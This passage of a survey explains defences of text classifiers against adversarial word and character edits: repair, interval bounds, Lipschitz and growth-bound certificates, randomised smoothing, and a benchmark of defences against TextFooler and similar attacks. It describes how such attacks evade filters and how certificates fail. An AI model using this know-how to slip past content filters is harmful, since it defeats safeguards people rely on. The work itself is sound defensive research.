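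*ExplainableGuard* (2025) prompts a language model to find suspicious typos, look-alikes and odd synonyms, correct them and explain each correction. Its published examples also start from finished attacks, and one shows a further risk. The model flagged the word "hate" for correction, on the grounds that an attacker had inserted it to reverse the sentiment. Someone who hated a film might write the same sentence, and correcting it would then reverse their honest opinion.

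Repair can fail even on random typos when the task depends on details. Zhu and colleagues tried spell-checking, asking the model to repair its own input, and having a stronger model repair it, but none of these consistently restored large models' accuracy on reasoning tasks. A detector that looked for words broken into unusual tokens found the damage reliably but could not recover the original words. Replacing the embeddings of damaged tokens with those of similar clean tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 42% to 52%, still far below the 80% it scored without typos. Reducing the model's attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by as much as 31 points, so those tokens evidently still carried useful information.

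Zhu and colleagues argue that typos disturb both the tokens and the model's attention, and that each remedy repairs only one. This cannot fully explain why spell-checking fails, because a perfect correction would restore the clean text and so repair both. The correctors must have missed some typos or chosen wrong words. A wrong word usually matters little in a film review, but one wrongly restored number in a mathematics problem changes the answer.

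## What can be proved by bounding a model's outputs?

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the right answer to a particular text and to every altered version of it in a stated perturbation set. The set therefore contains no adversarial examples, however an attacker searches it and however much the attacker knows about the defence. A better attack can't lower a model's certified accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy measured under attack.

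The guarantee covers only texts in the set, so a proof about one list of synonyms does not cover a synonym missing from the list, a typo or an added word. Robust encodings had a guarantee of this kind, and Charmer broke them every time once it could make edits outside the assumed set. A proof also doesn't establish that the original label is correct for every text in the set. Each new text needs its own proof, so certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often a proof will succeed on future texts.

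The most direct proof is to check every altered version of a text, but most film reviews have far too many versions to check. One can instead calculate limits on the model's outputs over the whole set at once. These limits are usually wider than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

### Putting a word's synonyms in a box

In 2019 Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues separately adapted interval bound propagation (IBP) from image research. For synonyms, it works as follows:

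1. Look up the embeddings of a word and all its permitted replacements. For each coordinate, record the smallest and largest value. These ranges form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. Work out what range each number in the next layer can take. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, a box from l to u becomes a box from W⁺l + W⁻u + b to W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.
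3. Apply the activation function to both ends of each range. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. At the last layer, compare the lowest possible logit for the correct label with the highest possible logit for every other label. If the correct label still wins, the text is certified.

Take the text "truly moving story" and a linear model with invented embeddings of two numbers. Each word adds twice its first number minus its second to the lead of "positive" over "negative":

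| Word and synonyms | Embeddings | Box | Original word adds | Worst synonym adds | Worst point in box adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly, really | (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| moving, touching, emotional | (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.2), (0.8, 0.6) | 0.7 to 0.9, 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| story, tale | (0.1, 0.4), (0.0, 0.3) | 0.0 to 0.1, 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
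| Total | | | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The lead can't fall below 0.4, so the model labels all 12 versions of the text positive. The computation grows with the number of words rather than the number of versions.

Now suppose the model also has a fixed bias of 0.5 towards "negative". The three totals become 1.1, 0.2 and −0.1. Every version is still positive, since even "really emotional tale" has a lead of 0.2, but the box no longer proves this because its total is −0.1. Its worst point for the second word is (0.7, 0.6), which combines the first number of "touching" with the second number of "emotional" and doesn't match any word's embedding.

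Boxes suit an attacker who may change every word. If the attacker can make only a few edits, a box around every position is far too generous, because it includes texts in which everything has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore start from the versions that are one edit away. To allow two edits, they move each of these points twice as far from the original text x. If two edits at different positions shift the embeddings by d₁ and d₂, then

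x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂),

so the text with both edits lies halfway between two of the stretched points. The same argument works for any number of edits. The program runs all the stretched points through the first layer, records the range of each result, and carries on with boxes from there.

### Training a model so that the proof succeeds

IBP can prove almost nothing about an ordinary model. Jia and colleagues therefore trained models to make the bounds useful, by minimising

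(1 − κ) × (loss on the clean text) + κ × (highest loss the box allows).

They began with boxes shrunk to a point and widened them during training. Using full-size boxes from the start cost five points of certified accuracy. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the program draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into tighter ones. Without that layer, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy in development. The final results on IMDB film reviews were:

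| Model and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, random synonyms added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of word vectors, IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Recurrent, IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the IBP-trained convolutional network lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range for sets this large. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

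Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% as a result. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help, so looser bounds, rather than a lack of capacity, may have limited its accuracy.

Giving a word and all its neighbours the same embedding would provide a guarantee with less computation. Jia and colleagues found that, in their vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would give 19,122 words the same embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because neighbours of neighbours form long chains. Synonym codes can avoid such chains only by giving some neighbours different codes, which removes the guarantee.

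Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of training on keyboard typos, using both HotFlip and their check of every permitted version:

| Training | Film reviews, up to 3 typos: clean | HotFlip | Every version | News, up to 2 typos: clean | HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
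| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On film reviews, adversarial training looked slightly better than IBP under the HotFlip attack, but an exhaustive check found adversarial examples for about two thirds of the reviews that HotFlip had failed to break. This is a strong argument for using proofs rather than attacks to measure robustness. The argument is weaker when the set of allowed perturbations is small. With up to three synonym swaps, IBP training reached 76.5% accuracy under the exhaustive check, compared with 74.6% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 81.7% compared with 85.0%.

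### Why the boxes grow loose

A box bounds each coordinate separately, so it includes combinations of values that the network can't produce. Suppose two neurons both copy a number x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Later layers widen this range further. Recurrent networks have long chains of such steps, which may explain why they did worst in the IBP results on IMDB. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and got no usable certificate, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

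*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two difficulties that transformers add. First, an attention layer multiplies vectors that both depend on the altered words, and multiplying their intervals ignores this shared dependence, which can make the bounds too loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two intervals gives −1 to 1. Second, attention makes every position depend on every other, so uncertainty about one word spreads to the whole text.

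Shi and colleagues replaced the fixed ends of each range with linear functions of earlier values. In the subtraction example, the program can then cancel the two copies of x and get 0. Products still have to be approximated. For x and y between 0 and 1, their upper bound on xy is x, so at x = 0.9 and y = 0.2 the bound is 0.9, while the product is 0.18. The bound y is also valid and gives 0.2 here, but it would be the worse choice if the two values were swapped.

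Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of two bounds a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), and good linear bounds for ReLU already exist. On ten small transformers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, their method was more precise than the 2020 method on most of 1,400 tasks, but it was slower.

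These proofs cover a ball around the embeddings of selected words, and the program looks for the largest ball within which the model's answer can't change. A synonym is covered only if its embedding falls inside that ball. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage". Their main competing method was six years old, which supports that description.

### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

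The usual interval methods assume that the text keeps its length, which rules out inserted and deleted characters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, deal with these through a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Their method, LipsLev, uses one character edit as the unit. Let g(S) be the margin by which the correct label's logit exceeds another label's for the text S, and let d be edit distance. If

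|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′)

for all texts S′, then k edits can lower the margin by at most kG. With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits leave at least 0.5, while three might flip the label. The number of edits the proof covers is g(S)/G, rounded down, for whichever wrong label gives the smallest result.

For a network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three factors:

- the most that one edit can change the embeddings, which is either the length of the longest character embedding (for an insertion or deletion) or the greatest distance between two of them (for a replacement)
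- the most that the convolutional layer can amplify a change, found by adding up the sizes of the slices of its filter, since a changed character meets each slice as the filter slides past
- the distance between the last layer's weights for the two labels

Multiplying the worst cases across layers overstates an edit's effect, because a real edit rarely causes the worst case in every layer. With ordinary training, G was at least 129 on the short film reviews of SST-2, and LipsLev certified none of them. The remedy is to divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

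These are the results on AG News for their most accurate model. The exhaustive check tried every text one edit away, up to 85,686 versions per item:

| Edits allowed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer | Exhaustive check | Certified by IBP | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 46.5% | too slow | not possible | 13.9% |

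LipsLev certified more texts than an adapted form of IBP, but at one edit the share it certified was 23 percentage points below the share on which an exhaustive check found the model robust. The Charmer attack's estimate was within 0.1 points of the exhaustive check, so on this model the attack estimated robustness much more accurately than the proof did.

LipsLev's great advantage is speed. It needs one run of the model and took about 0.01 seconds per news item, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for IBP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the gain at four to seven orders of magnitude, but their timings across four datasets show a speedup of roughly 900 to 165,000 times, or three to five orders.

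The results varied widely between datasets. On SST-2, no model had more than 18.7% certified accuracy at one edit or 1.8% at two. The constraint on G also lowered clean accuracy there by 20 to 26 points compared with ordinary training. On a collection of real and fake news articles, certified accuracy at two edits reached 75.3%, though that test used only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, presumably because one character matters less in them.

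All the tested models were single-layer convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. The researchers name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. A tokeniser can turn one edit into several changed tokens, and that step has no known Lipschitz constant. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokeniser but perform poorly on some classification tasks. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, so no single G would hold for all texts.

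### Bounding how steeply the output can change

Growth-bound methods bound the derivatives of a model's outputs. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* defines a growth bound matrix (GBM) M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the absolute value of the derivative of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the input space. If a word swap shifts each input j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which pushes the model towards outputs that change less when the input changes. One pass of training for a recurrent network on IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for IBP.

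Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature. Their "smooth growth bound tensor" T bounds the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope itself changes, and the change in output i is then at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

They derive T for LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, and for convolutional networks. For the convolutional networks, they use a smooth activation function because T has no effect with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

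S-GBT's formula can't give a tighter certificate than GBM's for the same model, although the paper presents it as tighter, because it adds a term that is never negative. With one input, M = 2, T = 4 and δ = 0.1, GBM allows a change of 0.2 and S-GBT allows 0.22. A curvature term would help if the first term used the actual slope at the original text. If that slope were 0.5, the limit would be 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

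The reported results aren't certificates either, because both papers use "certified robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under attacks such as PWWS and particle swarm. Neither reports the share of texts proved robust. For recurrent networks, S-GBT bounds only the last step in each reading direction, so a full proof would also have to account for how a swapped word affects all the earlier steps.

S-GBT's headline result is 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers under the particle swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for GBM. Bouri and colleagues counted only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, and its clean accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts survived. The GBM figure comes from the earlier GBM paper, which sampled test texts at random. If that figure counts all of them, as the description suggests, S-GBT did worse than GBM here, and the same conversion removes its advantage in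 every other comparison in the S-GBT paper. These figures don't show that training for low curvature is useful, though it may be.

### The distance to large language models

None of these methods has certified a large language model. The proofs with high certified accuracy are for networks with a few layers, and the newest work on transformers covers models only up to the size of TinyBERT. A BERT-based classifier trained with GBM had 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, but the paper derives its matrices only for other kinds of layer, so they can't bound how much a swapped word changes BERT's output.

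A chatbot would also need a different kind of guarantee, because these certificates apply to a single choice among a few fixed labels, while a chatbot makes a new choice at every token. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds even for translation.

Even for a small classifier, a developer has to decide whether the proof is worth the lost accuracy. Jia and colleagues gave up eight points of clean accuracy for a guarantee against at most eight listed substitutes per word, while TextFooler considers up to 50. That trade could be worthwhile for a filter whose likely attacks stay within a known set, such as typos on neighbouring keys, but it is a poor one if the attacker can pick a word that isn't on the list. Larger models need proofs that don't require tracking values through every layer. Methods that randomly mask or delete words avoid this by using only the model's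 predictions.

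## What can be proved by randomly masking or deleting words?

Randomised smoothing can give almost any classifier a provable guarantee using only the classifier's answers. The defender makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If the defender makes the variants by deleting most of the words, any word an attacker has changed will be missing from most of them and can't affect how the classifier labels them. The method comes from image research, where the random change is noise added to the pixels.

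The score of label y for a text x is the probability that the original classifier f assigns y to a random variant z of x, p_y(x) = P[f(z) = y]. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest score. To certify that label, the defender needs a bound on how much the attacker's edits can change the scores.

### A guarantee from deleted words

Suppose the defender deletes each word with probability p, independently of the others, and the attacker has replaced r words. Now delete the same positions from the original text and the altered one. With probability p^r, all r replaced words vanish, the two variants are identical, and f gives them the same label. The labels can differ only if at least one replaced word survives, which has probability 1 − p^r. No label's score can move by more than that, so

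p_y(x′) ≥ p_y(x) − (1 − p^r).

With p = 0.9 and a top score of 0.80, the limits are:

| Words replaced | Chance that all vanish | Largest possible change | Lowest possible top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.456 |

After three replacements, the label is still guaranteed a majority. After four, another label could have a share as high as 0.544, so the proof covers at most three replacements. This maximum is the text's certified radius.

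The argument holds whatever the replacement words are, and it can start from either the original or the altered text. A filter receives only the altered text, but if that text has a radius of three, every text within three replacements of it gets the same label, including the original if no more than three words were replaced.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced random deletion to detect malicious software, treating each program as a string of bytes. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text and improved the guarantee for tasks with more than two labels. For example, if the top label scores 0.80 and the runner-up 0.05, four replacements leave the top label with at least 0.456 and the runner-up with at most 0.394, so the answer cannot change even though the top label may lose its majority.

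The deletion rate p limits the radius r. Even if every variant gets the same label, the proof requires p^r to stay above one half, which allows 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. On one collection of Windows programs, RS-Del's median radii at the last three rates were 6, 13 and 68 bytes, the maximum possible, so the deletion rate, not the classifier's confidence, limited the proof for at least half of the programs. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy was 91% at 128 byte edits.

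### Why deletion also covers insertions

If the attacker inserts a word, the defender deletes it with probability p, leaving a random variant of the original text. The label's new score is therefore at least p times the old one.

If the attacker deletes a word, the same reasoning runs the other way. A share p of the original text's variants lacked that word anyway, and these have the same distribution as the variants of the shortened text. In the worst case, every variant that kept the word had voted for the correct label. Removing those votes leaves a score of at least (p_y(x) − (1 − p))/p. For p = 0.9 and a starting score of 0.80, this gives:

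| Attacker's edit | Lowest score after 1 edit | After 3 edits | Edits before the majority is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 0.700 | 0.529 | 3 |
| Insert a word | 0.720 | 0.583 | 4 |
| Delete a word | 0.778 | 0.726 | 8 |

Replacements do the most harm, so the limit for r replacements also holds for any mixture of r edits. The certificate therefore covers every text within a word-level edit distance of r.

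A misspelled word counts as one replacement, however many of its letters have changed. Adding a space inside a word, as in "f oolish", counts as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. Unlike robust encodings, CERT-ED does not restrict which letters an attacker may change, but its guarantee no longer holds once the edits affect too many words.

### Synonyms, masks and deletions

Other random changes lead to different certificates:

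| Method | Random change | Perturbation set certified |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Replaces words with related ones | Any number of swaps, all from a known synonym table |
| RanMASK | Hides a fixed share of the words | Up to d words replaced with anything |
| RS-Del | Deletes bytes or larger units | Up to r insertions, deletions and replacements |
| CERT-ED | Deletes words | The same, counted in words |

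Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give every word two lists. One holds the synonyms that the attacker may use, and the other holds up to 100 related words from which the defender draws at random. If the attacker changes "superb" to "splendid", the defender draws from the list for "splendid" instead. When the two lists share 95 of their 100 words, the swap makes no difference to 95% of the draws. Let qᵢ be the smallest such overlap between the list for word i and the lists for its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, the scores move by at most

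1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Three words with overlaps of 0.95 together contribute a possible change of 0.143. Words from a small family of synonyms contribute nothing, because the whole family shares one list. SAFER can therefore certify changes to every word at once.

On IMDB film reviews, SAFER reached 81.2% certified accuracy with a convolutional network, compared with 79.7% for the better of two interval-bound methods under the same synonym table. It reached 87.4% with BERT, for which interval bounds had been useless. The results depended heavily on the size of the defender's lists. With the convolutional network, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of 1,000 words reduced clean accuracy to 67.5% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 65.1%.

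SAFER's weakness is that the defender must know the attacker's synonyms. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) attacked a BERT model defended by SAFER on the same kind of reviews. Its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 23.8% under TextFooler, 30.9% under PWWS and 38.2% under BAE. These results don't contradict the certificate, because PWWS and BAE use many words that will be missing from SAFER's table. Moon and colleagues propose a different method, which adds noise inside the network, but its certificate is a distance between embeddings, which doesn't translate into a number of words.

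RanMASK needs no synonym table. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide a fixed share of the words behind blanks. If a text has n words, s of them stay visible and the attacker has replaced d, the chance that none of the replaced words is visible is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a 40-word text with four visible words and three replaced ones, this is 0.723, almost the same as the 0.729 for random deletion. More than half of the items in AG News had a certificate against any five replacements. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to the models that rank search results.

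RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover a text with even one inserted word. But its blanks show the classifier where words are missing and how long the text was, which deletion doesn't. That may be why RanMASK did better than CERT-ED on short news items in Huang and colleagues' comparison. At a masking or deletion rate of 90%, RanMASK's median radius was four and CERT-ED's was three. On four collections of longer texts, CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy at that rate and a radius at least as large, even though its certificate covers more kinds of edit.

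### Why the proof is statistical

A 40-word text has 2⁴⁰ possible deletion patterns, about a trillion, so nobody can calculate the scores exactly. The defender estimates them by sampling instead. CERT-ED does this as follows:

1. Make 1,000 random variants of the text, classify them, and take the commonest label as the answer.
2. Make 4,000 new variants and count the votes for each label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for the top label's score and an upper one for the runner-up's, so that both hold with 95% confidence.
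4. Work out the radius from these bounds instead of the raw estimates.

The number of samples affects what the defender can prove. In a task with two labels, if the model assigns the top label to 3,200 of 4,000 variants, the estimate is 0.80 and a 95% lower bound is about 0.79, which is enough to certify three replacements. If it assigns that label to 80 of 100 variants, the estimate is the same but the bound is about 0.72, which is enough for only two.

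The 95% confidence level applies to each text separately, so among 1,000 certificates, as many as 50 could be expected to be based on a score that the sample overestimated. RS-Del and CERT-ED can lower this risk by using a higher confidence level, but this gives smaller radii or requires more samples.

The proof also applies to the exact scores, while a working filter estimates them by a vote among a limited number of variants. In the worked example, three replacements could cut the correct label's score to 0.529. That label would then fail to win a majority about 3.5% of the time in a vote among 1,000 variants, and about 30% of the time in a vote among 100. A filter can treat a close vote as undecided, but then it gives no answer.

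### How much text can one delete?

A higher deletion rate raises the ceiling on the radius but leaves the classifier less to read. Developers therefore train the classifier on texts with words deleted, since one trained on whole texts usually does badly on fragments. Huang and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by the median certified radius in words:

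| Deletion rate | News topics (38 words on average) | IMDB reviews (231) | Spam (228) | Unreliable news (270) | Satirical news (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 94.8% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 | 99.3%, 0 | 95.0%, 0 |
| 80% | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 | 98.9%, 3 | 95.6%, 2 |
| 90% | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 | 93.2%, 5 |
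| 95% | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 96.1%, 10 | 92.1%, 8 |
| 99% | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 | 86.9%, 19 | 85.8%, 16 |

A median radius of 6 for spam means at least half of the emails had a certificate against six edits. The classifier labeled 97.8% of all the emails correctly, so its certified accuracy at six edits was at least 48%.

Long texts are easier to certify because more words remain after deletion. At a 95% deletion rate, a satirical article keeps about 19 words, which often suffice to recognise its style, while a news item keeps two. At 99%, about two thirds of the variants of a 38-word news item are empty, and on those the classifier can only guess among four topics. But the certificates for long texts cover a smaller share of the text. Eight edits are 2% of an average satirical article, while three edits are 8% of an average news item.

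Length isn't the only thing that affects the radius. The reviews and emails are about equally long, but at 95% the median radius is 3 for reviews and 10 for emails. An email contains many signs of spam, while the verdict in a review may depend on one word.

For such tasks, a large radius can even be a fault. Huang and colleagues point out in *RS-Del* that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a classifier with a radius of one on the first sentence must get the second one wrong.

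The certified radii are also small compared with the number of words attackers change. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review, while CERT-ED certifies only two or three.

### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

One deletion rate can't suit both a 50-word review and a 900-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore make the rate depend on the number of words n:

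deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is roughly the number of words to keep. For IMDB they used p_min = 0.9 and k = 23. A 230-word review then loses 90% of its words and a 920-word review loses 97.5%, so both keep about 23. Shorter reviews stay at 90%, since a lower rate could reduce their radius to zero.

This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The new limits depend only on the scores, the lengths of the two texts and the length of the longest sequence of words they share. The program can therefore try every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, and keep the worst result.

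A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group. These are the clean accuracies, followed by the mean certified radius:

| Method | Yelp business reviews | IMDB reviews | Spam | Unreliable news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
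| AdaptDel+ | 56.2%, 0.77 | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The Yelp task has five labels, one for each star rating, and an unsmoothed classifier scored only 69.3% on it.

The paper reports that the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts in the set by several million.

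Some of the gain may also come simply from deleting more words. Raising CERT-ED's deletion rate to 95% gave a median radius of 10 for both spam and unreliable news, with clean accuracies of 97.8% and 96.1%. Medians and means aren't directly comparable, but AdaptDel+ may have little advantage over a well-chosen fixed rate on those two datasets.

### Attacks on AdaptDel

The researchers also ran five published attacks on AdaptDel. BAE-I is the version of BAE that inserts words, and CLARE may insert, replace or merge words. Each attack tried to alter 200 texts from each collection. The accuracies under attack were:

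| Texts | Clean accuracy | BAE-I | CLARE | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 86–89% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| Spam | 96–98% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Unreliable news | 98–99% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

CERT-ED did about as well, which suggests that AdaptDel's larger radii brought no clear benefit against these attacks.

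The attacks queried the defended model directly, but as with RS&V, the same text gets a different score each time. With the 100 random variants per query used here, a score of 0.80 would typically vary by about 0.04, and the attacks didn't average repeated queries to reduce this noise. They were also limited to 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and the researchers counted an attack that ran out of time as a failure. An attack that accounted for the randomness, or had more queries and time, could therefore push accuracy lower.

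The RS-Del paper used a more suitable test. It adapted gradient-based attacks to the random deletions, ran every attack five times on each program, and counted an attack as successful if any run worked. Of the models compared, RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks.

### The cost, and large language models

CERT-ED and AdaptDel classify 5,000 variants to certify one text. Deletion shortens the variants, which keeps this practical for a model of RoBERTa's size. On one data-centre GPU, certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. At AdaptDel's speed, certifying a million reviews a day would take about 34 such GPUs running continuously. A filter that needs only the predicted label, without a certificate, can skip 4,000 of the 5,000 variants.

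Smoothing uses only a model's answers, so it can in principle certify a large language model that the defender queries over the internet. But thousands of calls per question would be expensive, and the defender often can't train such a model to read text with missing words. One solution is to fill in the missing words before the model reads the text. An earlier method had the language model fill them in itself, which adds more calls.

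Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, try to reduce the cost:

1. A language model shortens the text to a fixed number of its most important words.
2. A program picks some of these at random and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet or with words that have similar embeddings.
3. Another program groups the resulting variants by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. Language models answer the remaining variants, and the commonest answer wins.

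Wang and colleagues report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier methods, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text, where one changed word might lead the language model to keep a different selection of words. Masking works because a hidden word has no influence, but if the program replaces a hidden word with one of its synonyms, the attacker's word still affects what the model reads. The formula also multiplies the largest possible change in the scores by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes the radius larger, so the proof's reliability depends on that factor.

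CluCERT's tests include mathematics word problems, which Wang and colleagues believe nobody had tried to certify before. Voting works well on such problems because their answers are numbers, and a program can count how often each one occurs. A chatbot's free-text replies would rarely match word for word, so a defender would first have to decide which replies count as the same answer.

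## Which defences hold up when they are compared and attacked on equal terms?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, synonym lists and limits for testing it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In their 2021 benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues ran the same tests on ten existing defences and one of their own, FreeLB++.

### One set of attacks for every defence

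Every defended model was a version of BERT, and the attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. An attacker had at most 50 replacements and 50 queries per word, and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. It could change up to 30% of the words in a news item (about 13) or 10% in an IMDB review (about 21). Li and colleagues limited replacements to 50 because longer lists barely lowered an undefended model's accuracy further. The defenders did not know the attackers' synonym lists.

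Three of the defences need a short introduction. MixADA trains on blends of clean and attacked texts, TA-VAT perturbs embeddings token by token, and InfoBERT uses information theory to decide which features a model should rely on. The table gives accuracies, with 1,000 texts for each attack:

| Defence | News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
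| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
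| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ performed best in every comparison except BERT-Attack on news, where RanMASK came first and ordinary FreeLB also did slightly better than FreeLB++. Adding attacked texts to the training data also worked well on news, but the developer has to know the attack in advance.

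Absolute accuracy depends on details that the shared limits don't fix. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) followed the same guidelines, but its undefended BERT kept 36.8% accuracy on news under TextFooler, compared with 19.1% in the first study. The gains over no defence differed less between the two studies. FreeLB added 12.5 points in the first and 13.1 in the second, RanMASK added 18.8 and 17.8, and SAFER added 12.7 and 9.9.

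### What FreeLB++ changes, and how it fared later

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit ε on how far the embeddings can be shifted, so the shift can grow to about the step length α times the number of steps. Li and colleagues used 30 steps for news and 10 for IMDB. Thirty steps require about 30 times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

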